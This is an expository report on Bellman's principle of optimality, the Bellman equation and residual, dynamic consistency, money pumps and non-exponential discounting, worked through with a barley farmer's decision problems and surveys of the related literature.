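# Bellman's principle of optimality, dynamic consistency and sequential money pumps

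## What does Bellman's principle of optimality say?

Bellman's principle of optimality concerns problems in which someone makes a series of decisions, each affecting the choices that come later. According to the principle, if a plan is the best one available at the start, then at any later point the rest of it is the best plan available from there. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, the mathematician Richard Bellman (1954) made the principle the foundation of dynamic programming, a general method for such problems, with applications from scheduling patients at a clinic to replacing factory machinery. Engineers and economists still use the method, and much of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) builds on it.

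People who study rational choice have a related worry. Someone who makes a plan today and no longer wants to follow it tomorrow seems easy to exploit, because a trader could sell them the plan today and a way out of it tomorrow. It is less clear whether an agent can be exploited like this when its estimates of the future don't fit together as Bellman's principle requires. One small example introduces most of the concepts needed to answer that question.

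### A tree with three choices

A farmer has harvested a crop of barley. She can sell it now for 10 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars), or pay 1 to store it until next season. The price then is equally likely to be high or low. The stored barley sells for 20 at the high price and 4 at the low one. At either price, she can instead feed it to her animals and save 6 on feed.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
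|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | sell | 10 | End |
| Harvest | store | −1 | High or Low, probability ½ each |
| High | sell | 20 | End |
| High | feed | 6 | End |
| Low | sell | 4 | End |
| Low | feed | 6 | End |

A *state* is everything about the present situation that counts, in the decision problem, as relevant to what can happen next. In the state Low, the farmer has barley in the barn and the market is poor. The state doesn't include what she hoped for at harvest. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "store, then sell if the price is high and feed if it is low". With two actions in each of three states, the farmer has eight policies. In some problems the past matters too, and a policy then has to give an action for every history. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, start from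 these history-based policies and work out when a summary of the history is enough.

Money next season is worth a little less to the farmer than money now. Her *discount function* d(t) is the weight she gives to a reward t steps away. Suppose d(t) = γᵗ with γ = 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of its rewards from there on, each multiplied by its weight. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the value of the best policy from that state.

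*Backward induction* finds these values by solving the tree from its last choices to its first, so the farmer predicts her later choices before she makes an earlier one. At High, selling brings 20 and feeding brings 6, so she will sell, and V(High) = 20. At Low, selling brings 4 and feeding brings 6, so she will choose feeding, and V(Low) = 6. At harvest, selling brings 10 and storing brings −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 6) = 10.7, so she should store, and V(Harvest) = 10.7.

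She has to work out her later choice before she can value storing. If she had assumed that stored barley always goes to market, she would have valued storing at −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 4) = 9.8 and sold at once. A wrong prediction about one later choice, in a state that occurs half the time, is enough to reverse her first choice.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, work through a longer example with random outcomes at every stage. A shop can stock at most two units of an item. Demand in each period is zero, one or two units, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the shop pays 1 for each unit it orders plus the square of any mismatch between stock and demand. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost. Starting with an empty shelf, the lowest expected cost is 1.3 with one period to go, 2.5 with two and 3.7 with three. Calculating each figure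 requires only the figures for the following period. In every period, the best policy is to order one unit if the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise.

This saves the farmer little work, since it replaces checking eight policies with making three comparisons. The saving matters more in larger problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a problem with 50 states and 50 actions in each has about 10⁸⁵ policies, but policy iteration, a method that uses state values to improve a policy in rounds, finds the best one in a handful of rounds. Bellman thought that the older approach of comparing complete sequences of decisions required far more information than anyone needs, since a chooser who knows what to do in the current state doesn't yet need to know what to do in later ones.

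### From the principle to the equation

Bellman wrote that if a policy is optimal, then whatever the initial state and first decision are, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy with regard to the ..." that results from that first decision.

The usual argument for this is by replacement, which Gammelli and colleagues illustrate with a route-finding example. A traveller wants to get from point a to point h at the lowest total cost. Going through d and e and then directly to h costs 8 + 3 + 8 = 19. But going from e to h through f and g costs only 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. Replacing the direct last leg with this detour reduces the total to 18, so the first route was not optimal. In the same way, if the remainder of any plan can be improved, improving it improves the whole plan.

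The argument assumes that the better remainder is available to swap in, and that improving the remainder improves the total. Problems with the second assumption come up later in this report.

The equation follows from the same reasoning in symbols. Write r(s, a) for the reward from taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′. With weights of the form γᵗ, a stream of rewards splits into its first term and a discounted copy of the same kind of sum:

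r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

So a chooser who takes action a in state s and then continues with policy π gets, in expectation,

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, π),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′, π) is the value of continuing with π from s′. The value V(s) is the largest such number over all first actions and all continuations. But the chooser can pick the continuation separately for each s′, and no probability is negative. The sum is therefore as large as it can be when the continuation is the best one from every s′, which means putting V(s′) in place of V(s′, π). What remains is a choice of the first action only:

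V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The *Bellman equation* sets a state's value equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next state. For the farmer at harvest, it is 10.7 = max(10, −1 + 0.9 × 13).

The first version in Bellman's paper had no discounting, and the whole payoff depended on the final state. If f_N(p) is the best payoff obtainable from state p with N decisions left, and decision k turns p into T_k(p), then f_N(p) = max over k of f_{N−1}(T_k(p)). When the next state depends on chance, the equation uses the average of f_{N−1} over the possible next states.

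Rosas and colleagues treat the version with rewards and discounting as a special case of a more general result. They show that recursions of this type hold when the dynamics, the total return and the treatment of uncertainty can all be broken down step by step in compatible ways. These are substantial assumptions about what the chooser cares about.

### The Bellman residual

Most agents do not know V. They work with a *value estimate*, a number V̂(s) that the agent assigns to a state for what it expects to gain from there on. The *Bellman residual* at a state is the right side of the Bellman equation minus the left, with the agent's own estimates on both sides:

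residual(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) ] − V̂(s)

*Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) uses the same sign convention, but its estimates are for state-action pairs.

Suppose the farmer overestimates the value of a bad market and sets V̂(Low) = 10, but correctly sets V̂(High) = 20 and V̂(Harvest) = 10.7. At Low the right side of the equation is max(4, 6) = 6, so the residual is 6 − 10 = −4. At High the residual is zero. At Harvest the right side is max(10, −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 10)) = 12.5, so the residual is 12.5 − 10.7 = 1.8.

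The residual at Harvest is not zero, even though the estimate of 10.7 is correct, because that estimate is inconsistent with another one that is wrong. If she raises V̂(Harvest) to 12.5, the residual at Harvest disappears, but the estimate is now off by 1.8. A residual measures the inconsistency between neighbouring estimates, and only indirectly their distance from the truth.

When the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, as it does in the farmer's tree, estimates with a residual of zero at every state must be the true values. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses this fact to certify that a proposed value function is optimal. In *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, Lee and Yang (2026) study agents that learn by directly minimizing the squared residual. They describe this approach as often less efficient in practice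 than dynamic programming, but more stable when the agent has to approximate its value function.

An agent that does not know the probabilities cannot compute the residual exactly. It sees one outcome at a time, and the difference between that outcome and its estimate is called the temporal-difference error. If the farmer's estimates are correct and she stores the barley, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 20 − 10.7 = 6.3 when the price is high and −1 + 0.9 × 6 − 10.7 = −6.3 when it is low. These errors average zero, as they should, but she sees only one of them in any season, so a nonzero error does not show that her estimates are inconsistent. With the hopeful estimate of 10 for Low, the two errors become 6.3 and −2.7, and their average is the residual of 1.8.

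A residual also doesn't have to cause harm. The hopeful farmer has a residual of size 4 at Low, but she still stores at harvest, sells at High and feeds at Low, exactly as she would with perfect estimates. A gloomy farmer with V̂(Low) = 2 has a residual of the same size, but he would value storing at 8.9, sell at once for 10, and lose 0.7 in expected value.

### States that turn up with probability zero

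The derivation of the Bellman equation put the best continuation into every term of a weighted sum. But a term with weight zero adds nothing to the sum, whatever continuation goes into it. Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, used this fact to build a counterexample. His policy takes a foolish action at the second stage, in a state that the process can reach but reaches with probability zero. The action doesn't change the policy's expected value, so the policy is optimal from the start even though its remainder from that state is plainly not optimal.

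A situation can be reachable and still have probability zero, as a variant of the barley example shows. Suppose next season's price is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 20. A price of exactly 7 is possible, but its probability is zero, as it is for every other exact price. If the farmer changes her best policy only by burning the barley when the price is exactly 7, her expected return stays the same.

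There are several ways to fix this. Where chance is involved, Gammelli and colleagues claim the principle only for states that are reachable under the optimal policy. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) defines a reachable state as one that the policy reaches with positive probability. This definition works well for trees like the farmer's first one, but it is less useful with a continuous range of prices, because no single price then counts as reachable.

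Piunovskiy (2009), in *When Bellman's Principle Fails*, gives a cleaner statement for problems with a finite number of steps and losses bounded on at least one side. A policy is optimal from the start if and only if its actions satisfy the Bellman equation with probability one. It is *uniformly* optimal, meaning best from every history, if and only if they satisfy the equation at every history. The barley-burning policy is optimal from the start but not uniformly optimal.

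Porteus concluded that people analysing such problems should work from the optimality equations, or from the definition of an optimal policy, and not use the principle. He noted that redefining optimality, as Karl Hinderer had done in 1970, can make the principle true, but only for a weaker notion of optimality. Sniedovich (1986), in *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, argued that readers had overlooked the special features of the model in which Bellman stated the principle. Much of this dispute seems to depend on what "optimal" means. The principle holds if it means "best from whatever state one is in", which is a fair reading of "whatever the initial state", because the barley-burning policy was then never optimal. If it means "best from this particular starting state", the principle needs the qualification "with probability one".

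Infinite payoffs cause a different failure, at a state the process is certain to reach. In an example from Piunovskiy, a random draw first gives the chooser an infinite expected gain. The process then always reaches a state where the chooser can gain a further 1 or 2. Taking 1 is worse at that state, but the expected total is infinite either way, so a policy that takes 1 is still optimal overall. The replacement argument fails because switching to 2 doesn't increase the expected total. Bounded rewards rule this out.

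Events to which an agent gives probability zero are harder to dismiss, at least when a second party is involved. If an agent gives probability zero to ever receiving a certain offer, its policy can be optimal given its own beliefs and still include an absurd response to that offer.

### Dynamic consistency and money pumps

*Dynamic consistency* means that a plan preferred now is still preferred when the time comes to carry out its later steps. Suppose the farmer plans at harvest to feed the barley to her animals if the price is low. She is dynamically consistent if she still wants to do that when the price turns out to be low.

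A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the agent paying for what it could have kept for free. If the agent loses no matter how chance events turn out, the loss is a *sure loss*.

A failure of dynamic consistency might allow a money pump. Suppose the farmer stores her barley under a contract that obliges her to sell it if the price is low. At harvest, she would rather feed it to the animals in that case, so she pays a trader 0.1 to change the obligation from selling to feeding. If the price is low next season, she will prefer to sell by then and pay another 0.1 to change the obligation back. That leaves her with her original contract and 0.2 poorer. If the price is high, the obligation never applies, and she has lost the first 0.1. In both cases she does worse than if she had never traded.

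The trader's scheme depends on the farmer not expecting to change her mind. If she did expect it, she would have little reason to pay for the first swap. It is harder to say whether a cleverer series of offers could still exploit her.

A nonzero Bellman residual raises a similar suspicion, but showing that it leads to a losing series of trades will take a separate argument. The hopeful farmer values her harvest at 10.7 and the best prospect it opens to her at 12.5, so she seems to put two values on the same thing. Yet she follows the best policy in every state and never wants to abandon it.

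## When does the principle hold, and is it the same as dynamic consistency?

The replacement argument behind Bellman's principle assumes that improving the rest of a plan improves the whole plan. This is true for a farmer who maximizes her expected money, but it can be false if she has a different goal. Whether it is false often depends on what she counts as part of her state.

### A debt of 10

Suppose the farmer owes 10 and will lose her farm unless this year's two sales bring in at least that much. She cares about nothing else, so she maximises the chance that her total reaches 10. The first sale brings 7 or 4, with probability ½ each. For the second, she can sell to a neighbour for a guaranteed 3, or ship the crop to a distant fair, where it sells for 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise brings nothing.

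If she has 7 in hand, the neighbour's 3 saves the farm for certain, and the fair saves it with probability 0.3. If she has 4, the neighbour's 3 is not enough, and the fair still saves it with probability 0.3. Her best plan is therefore "neighbour after 7, fair after 4", which saves the farm with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65.

Now suppose her state records only that the second crop is ready, and not what the first one sold for. A policy must then treat both cases the same way. Always choosing the neighbour saves the farm with probability 0.5, and always choosing the fair saves it with probability 0.3. Tossing a coin gives a probability in between, so no policy on this state reaches 0.65.

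The principle also fails on this state. Taken by itself, the second sale reaches 10 with probability 0.3 at the fair and never with the neighbour, so the fair looks like the best remainder. But if she switches to the fair in the case where she has 7, her chance of keeping the farm drops from 0.65 to 0.3. She is also dynamically inconsistent, because at the start she plans to sell to the neighbour if the first sale brings 7, but later, looking only at the second crop, she prefers the fair.

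Both ways of selling the second crop bring in 3 on average, so a farmer who maximised expected money would be indifferent between them whatever the first crop had sold for. She has a property that the indebted farmer lacks, which *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) calls *memorylessness*. A chooser with this property ranks any two futures from a given state the same way, whatever path led there.

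### Enlarging the state

The remedy is to add the running total to the state. Let W(c) be the best chance of keeping the farm when the first sale has brought in c. Then W(7) = max(1, 0.3) = 1 and W(4) = max(0, 0.3) = 0.3, and the value at the start is their average, 0.65. For any number of sales,

Wₜ(s, c) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, r | s, a) Wₜ₊₁(s′, c + r),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and rewards r, and the final value is 1 if the total is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. Nothing counts as a reward along the way. The whole payoff depends on the final state, as it did in Bellman's first version of the equation.

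Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's *stock*. With discounting, they update it to (c + r)/γ at each step, which keeps past and future rewards in the same units. They show that with stock in the state, their version of dynamic programming can maximise the expected value of any function of the total if the number of steps is finite and there is no discounting. Without stock, they note, it can handle only exponential functions (the plain total is a limiting case). Exponential functions work without stock because exp(k(c + x)) = exp(kc) × exp(kx), so a past total of c multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number and leaves their ranking unchanged.

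The farmer could equally well record how much she still needs, since being 3 short is the same as having 7. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) does this by including a target level in the state, to minimise the probability that the total reward fails to exceed that target.

This depends on the number of steps being finite. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses at each step between collecting a reward of 1 and stopping, or collecting nothing and waiting. It wants to maximise the chance that its discounted total reward exceeds zero. Waiting any finite number of steps does no harm, because the agent can still collect the reward afterwards and its discounted value will still be positive. Waiting therefore satisfies the recursion at every step, yet an agent that always waits never gets anything. They show that a continuity condition on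 the objective prevents this failure when rewards are discounted, but they leave open whether the condition is necessary.

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, argue that dynamic consistency always depends on the information used to make decisions. In their first example, a manager fixes a list of decisions about a stock of goods in advance. If an unforeseen disturbance changes the stock, the rest of the list is no longer optimal, but a rule that gives a decision for every possible stock level remains optimal.

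They then add a constraint on the probability of some final outcome, which makes the problem inconsistent again. Suppose the farmer accepts only plans with at most a 10% chance of ruin. Half the time the weather is good and she runs no risk. In bad weather she plans a gamble with a 20% chance of ruin, so the plan just meets the limit. But if bad weather comes and she applies the 10% limit afresh, it rules out the gamble she had planned. She can fix this by recording that her allowance in bad weather is 20%. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) likewise adds a state variable to recover dynamic programming, and suggests that this variable is the minimum information needed.

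Enlarging the state does not always work. *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom-Mirman preferences in continuous time* (2024) confirms that adding the running total to the state restores consistency for a chooser who values a nonlinear function of accumulated reward. Adding the total doesn't help if the reward functions change with the date at which the chooser evaluates the plan, as they do under most non-exponential discounting. In *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), the chooser's criterion changes with the state too. The ordinary recursion then fails, and the paper proves a modified one with extra terms for the change in value due only to changing preferences.

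### From dynamic consistency to the Bellman equation

The derivation in the previous section started with rewards and arrived at a recursion. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts with preferences and derives the rewards. The things a chooser compares are *prospects*, each made up of a state s and a policy Π to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. Pitis assumes the following:

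| Assumption | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Markov preference | The ranking of prospects does not depend on the date or on earlier events | The state is enough to value the future |
| Asymmetry and negative transitivity | The chooser's comparisons fit into one ranking, with ties allowed | Prospects have an order |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | The value of a lottery is the average of its parts |
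| Continuity | No prospect is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it still decides every comparison | One real number is enough to value a prospect |
| Irrelevance of unrealizable actions | The chooser is indifferent between policies that lead to the same process | "Take a, then follow Π" has a single value |
| Dynamic consistency | The ranking of continuations is the same just before an action as just after it | Values before and after the action are linked |
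| Horizon continuity | Following Π for n steps and then another policy is worth almost as much as following Π, once n is large | The distant future eventually stops mattering |

The first six are enough to prove that numbers R(s, a) and γ(s, a) exist, with γ(s, a) positive, such that for every continuation Π

V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[V(s′, Π)].

Here aΠ means taking action a and then following Π, and E is the average over next states.

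The proof fixes s and a and lets Π vary. Just before the action, the chooser ranks continuations by V(s, aΠ). Just after it, but before chance has settled the next state, the chooser ranks them by E[V(s′, Π)]. Dynamic consistency makes these rankings identical, including the rankings of lotteries over continuations. By a uniqueness result in expected-utility theory, if the averages of two sets of values rank all lotteries the same way, one set is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So V(s, aΠ) equals E[V(s′, Π)] multiplied by a positive number γ(s, a), plus a constant R(s, a). Neither γ(s, a) nor R(s, a) depends on Π, because the proof fixes only s and a.

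For example, suppose three continuations are worth 0, 4 and 10 after the action, and that before it the worst is worth 2 and the best 11. After the action, the middle continuation is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best one with probability 0.4 and the worst with probability 0.6. Dynamic consistency requires the two to be equally good before the action as well, so the middle continuation's earlier value must be 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.6. This equals 2 + 0.9 × 4, so R = 2 and γ = 0.9 fit all three continuations.

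Because γ is positive, any continuation that raises E[V(s′, Π)] also raises V(s, aΠ). The replacement argument therefore works as before and gives the Bellman equation, with γ(s, a) in place of a constant.

Pitis requires dynamic consistency only before and after the action, not after chance has determined the next state. One plan can be better than another on average and still be worse in one state. This doesn't conflict with the principle, because someone looking for the best plan can combine the better parts of both.

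The theorem doesn't imply the constant discount factor that most reinforcement learning uses. Its discount factor γ(s, a) can vary with the state and action, and can exceed 1 for some actions. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the agent can jump down a level but not climb back up. These values, together with values for routes that switch paths, satisfy all the axioms, but no three-state model with constant γ below 1 reproduces them. With γ = 0.9, a model fitted to the optimal policy values two of the paths at −30 and −20, which puts them in the wrong order.

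However, for every constant γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward function that has the same optimal policy and gives that policy the correct value in every state. The errors are confined to suboptimal policies, so they matter mainly if the agent never finds the optimal one.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a similar recursion from different primitives. They rank completed paths through the states and assume the expected-utility axioms and memorylessness. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. They need a further axiom to get the ordinary sum of rewards. Because both sets of primitives lead to nearly the same formula, it is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of Pitis's setup.

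### Randomising agents and preferences with a memory

Pitis (2019) let continuations include random choices by the agent and treated these like any other lottery. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) distinguishes chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which the agent makes, and applies the independence axiom only to lotteries over deterministic plans. Expected utility and dynamic consistency then fix the Bellman relation only for deterministic continuations. They leave open the value of reaching a state where the agent will choose at random.

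Pitis fills this gap by assuming that the same R and γ apply to the values of such states. Further axioms about how the agent's choice probabilities respond to its options then give the *soft Bellman equation*, which replaces the maximum over actions with (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. The soft value is higher than the agent's average payoff, and Pitis interprets the difference as the value of being able to choose.

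This affects what counts as an inconsistent estimate. For example, if a final state has three actions that each give a reward of 1, and β = 1, the soft equation gives the state a value of 1 + log 3, or about 2.10. The ordinary equation gives it a value of 1, so an agent with perfect soft values has an ordinary Bellman residual of −1.10. The residual arises because the two equations value choice differently, and the agent loses no reward in this state because all three actions give the same reward.

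Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, relaxes two other assumptions. Preferences may depend on the whole history, and the chooser need not average over outcomes. Haskell's version of dynamic consistency is that if one plan's continuation is at least as good as another's in every possible next state, and both plans start in the same way, then the first plan is at least as good now. With several further axioms and a technical condition on the available plans, the value of a plan after history h takes the form

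U(h, plan) = W(h, c, M(h, next-period values)),

where c is what the chooser consumes now. The function M condenses the values in the possible next states into one number, and W combines that number with current consumption. Pitis's relation corresponds to the case where M is the average and W adds a reward to a multiple of it.

Haskell also works out how much history the state must retain. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same physical state, give every continuation plan the same value, and remain equivalent after every further step they could share. No recursive description of the same preferences can use a coarser state. By this test, the indebted farmer need not record her exact total. A first sale of 8 would be equivalent to one of 7, since in both cases the neighbour saves the farm for certain and the fair saves it with probability 0.3. Haskell proves that if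 the available choices also depend only on this state, and some continuity conditions hold, then a Bellman recursion holds on this state and the resulting policy is optimal among all history-dependent policies.

The recursion is weaker than Pitis's in one respect, because M need not respond to every improvement. Suppose the barley farmer from the previous section judges the future by its worst case. The worst case is 6 whether she feeds at both prices or sells at the high price and feeds at the low one. "Always feed" is therefore optimal from the start, even though selling is better once the price is high. Backward induction would have her sell at the high price, so it finds a policy that is best in every state, but not every policy that is best at the start is best in every state.

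### Optimal policies without rewards

Haskell still assigns numerical values to plans. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) start with only a ranking of probability distributions over complete histories. They assume the ranking is complete (any two distributions are comparable) and transitive. They also assume that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same share of any C leaves the mixture containing B at least as good as the one containing A. This is one direction of the independence axiom. They don't assume the converse, that if the mixture containing B is at least as good, then B is at least as good as A.

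With finitely many steps, observations and actions, these assumptions guarantee that some deterministic policy is best from every attainable history. A policy is best in this sense if and only if, at each history, following it is at least as good as taking any other action once and then returning to it. The usual Bellman equations are the special case of this condition in which a reward function expresses the ranking.

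A tie-breaking rule is one of their examples of a ranking that no reward function can express. Suppose the farmer cares first about expected money, and uses the chance of keeping her farm only to break ties. The neighbour and the fair both bring in 3 on average, so she again chooses the neighbour after 7 and the fair after 4. But if the fair paid 3.001 on average, she would always go there, regardless of her chance of keeping the farm. No single number can represent a ranking in which any difference in expected money, however small, outweighs any difference in that chance. Pitis's continuity axiom excludes this ranking, but backward induction handles it easily.

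They also show that a complete and transitive ranking is not enough. In their counterexample, a fair coin determines what the agent observes after each action. The ranking counts one action as good if a particular opening sequence is sure to have occurred, and as bad otherwise. The best plan at the start avoids that action, because the opening is not yet certain. Once the opening has occurred, the best plan includes the action, so no policy is best at both points.

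Enlarging the state can't help here, because these policies can already use the entire history. The problem is that the ranking violates the mixing condition. The Allais choices, a well-known pattern of human preferences, have the same problem.

### Dynamic programming without subtree perfectness

So far the chooser has always been able to say which of two plans is at least as good. *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) drops this assumption and studies choosers with imprecise probabilities, who use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Such a chooser may be unable to compare two options, so a choice rule returns a set of acceptable ones. In the paper's problems, the chooser picks a complete path in advance, collects uncertain payoffs along it, and learns their values only at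 the end.

In their version, Bellman's principle requires the remainder of every acceptable plan to be acceptable for the part of the tree that is left. *Subtree perfectness* is stronger. It also requires that, if any acceptable plan leads to a subtree, every plan acceptable for that subtree is the remainder of some acceptable plan for the whole tree.

To see the difference, suppose the farmer thinks the probability of a dry summer is between 0.4 and 0.6. She can let a field to a tenant, who will pay 1 if the summer is dry and 11 if it is wet. If she keeps the field, she can plant barley or beans.

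| Option | Dry summer | Wet summer | Expected value at 0.4 | Expected value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the field | 1 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Barley | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Beans | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose she follows *maximality*, which means she accepts an option unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in her range. If she has already kept the field, barley and beans are both acceptable, since each does better at one end of the range. At the start, letting the field and planting barley are acceptable, but planting beans is not, because letting pays 1 more than beans in any weather.

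Backward induction gets this right. It keeps both crops at the later choice, then drops beans when it compares them with letting the field. But subtree perfectness fails, because beans are acceptable at the later choice and no acceptable plan from the start includes them. If the farmer keeps the field in order to plant barley and then applies her rule again, the rule allows her to plant beans. That would leave her exactly 1 worse off than letting the field, whatever the weather.

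*E-admissibility*, a rule that accepts an option if it is best for at least one probability in the range, gives the same results in this example. Huntley and Troffaes show that both rules always allow dynamic programming but violate subtree perfectness. They prove that dynamic programming finds exactly the acceptable plans if and only if the rule satisfies the principle of optimality and still accepts the same options when some unacceptable ones are removed.

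Dynamic programming can fail even when the options are completely ranked. Suppose the farmer judges each option by its lowest expected value over her range of probabilities, a rule called Γ-maximin. Offered a choice between a certain 4.5 and the barley, she takes the 4.5, because the barley's lowest expected value is 4. But if she already holds a contract that pays 10 in a wet summer, she prefers the barley, because it brings her total to a certain 10, while the lowest expected total with the 4.5 is only 8.5. Huntley and Troffaes trace failures of this kind to the fact that lowest expected values are not additive. In this example, she could restore the recursion by including the contract in her state.

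They remark that the principle and subtree perfectness are almost identical under a complete ranking, and that they know of no familiar rule that separates the two in the relevant way. This is probably why textbooks often treat them as one idea.

### Which condition implies which

Even for a chooser who can compare everything, the principle still differs from dynamic consistency in Pitis's sense, because it concerns only the best plans rather than the ranking of all plans. Suppose the farmer ranks three plans, from best to worst, A, B, C at the start and A, C, B later. If A is available, she carries it out and the principle holds. Without A, she will plan B and later want C. So the principle can hold in one decision problem even though the chooser is dynamically inconsistent about other plans. If it holds in every problem that can be built from the same plans, a strict reversal like this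 is impossible.

The table covers problems with finitely many steps and actions and a fixed description of the state. Changing that description can change whether a condition holds, as it did for the farmer with the debt.

| If | then | assuming | Does the reverse hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences are dynamically consistent | V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[V(s′, Π)] with γ positive | expected utility, Markov preference and irrelevance of unrealizable actions | Yes |
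| This relation holds with γ positive | every policy that is best from the start remains best in each state it reaches with positive probability | the same | No, since inferior plans can change places |
| Mixing never reverses a ranking | some policy is best from every attainable history, and backward induction finds it | a complete and transitive ranking | No, since a particular problem may have such a policy anyway |
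| A choice rule is subtree perfect | dynamic programming finds exactly the acceptable plans | uncertain payoffs that the chooser learns only at the end | No: maximality and E-admissibility are counterexamples |

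## What happens to a plan when preferences change with time?

The farmer with the debt could make her plans consistent by keeping a running total. Better records don't help a person whose preference between two rewards changes as both get closer, because even if she knows everything about the past, she may not want tomorrow what she planned today.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the classic statement of this problem. A consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up by some final date, and picks the best plan for consuming it. His means and desires then turn out as he expected. Strotz asked whether the consumer would keep to the plan if he were free to reconsider it, and concluded that in general he would not.

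People may care more about some dates than others because of the dates themselves or because of how far away they are. Only the second reason can lead them to abandon a plan when they have learned nothing new. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September. If it matters to him because that day is his birthday, its importance stays the same as the day approaches, but if it matters less now because the day is far off, its importance will probably grow.

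### Why only exponential weights work

Suppose that at date τ the consumer gives consumption at date t the weight d(t − τ), so the weight depends only on the delay. Write m(t) for the marginal utility at date t, meaning the undiscounted gain from consuming one more unit then. At date 0, his best plan must satisfy

d(s) m(s) = d(t) m(t)

for any two dates s and t on which he consumes something. If one side were larger, he could improve the plan by moving a little consumption to that date. When he reconsiders at a later date τ, the same reasoning requires

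d(s − τ) m(s) = d(t − τ) m(t).

One plan can satisfy both conditions only if d(t)/d(s) = d(t − τ)/d(s − τ), which means that the relative weight of two dates must not change as they get closer. In Strotz's example, a consumer dividing goods between 1957 and 1958 must give the two years the same relative weight in 1957 as he did in 1956.

Suppose the two dates are n and n + 1, and he reconsiders at date n. The condition becomes d(n + 1)/d(n) = d(1)/d(0) for every n. If γ is this constant ratio and d(0) = 1, then d(n) = γⁿ, which is exponential discounting. Exponential discounting is also sufficient for consistency, because moving the date of evaluation forward by τ multiplies every remaining weight by the same number, γ^(−τ), which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

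The result shows only that a chooser with any non-exponential discount function d changes her mind in some decision problem, but she doesn't abandon every plan.

Such a problem is easy to construct for the *hyperbolic* discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t), which psychologists and economists often use to describe how people discount future rewards. Suppose a merchant offers the farmer either 10 on day 1 or 16 on day 2.

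| Day of evaluation | 10 on day 1 | 16 on day 2 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/2 = 5 | 16/3 = 5.33 | 16 |
| Day 1 | 10 | 16/2 = 8 | 10 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 16, but on day 1 she wants the 10. This is because on day 0 she gives day 2 two-thirds of the weight of day 1, while on day 1 she gives it only half. The smaller reward is 0.625 of the larger, which lies between these two ratios, so her preference reverses. If the merchant offered 12 instead of 10, she would prefer the earlier payment on both days, and if he offered 6, she would prefer to wait on both.

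Many people show the same pattern. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

### Weights tied to the calendar

Strotz's theorem assumes that a chooser uses the same function of delay throughout life. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) drop this assumption in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. Their agent can have new weights at every step, where dₜᵏ is the weight it gives at step k to a reward at step t. They prove that such an agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that dₜᵏ = αₖdₜ¹ for every t from k onwards. This means that the weights on the remaining rewards can change from step to step only by a common factor, which keeps their ratios the same.

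Their proof generalizes the merchant's offer. If the ratio between the weights of two dates differs between step 1 and step k, they choose a smaller, earlier reward whose size relative to the larger, later one lies between the two ratios. The agent then prefers one reward at step 1 and the other at step k. Conversely, if the ratios stay the same, the weights have all been multiplied by the same positive number. This multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best.

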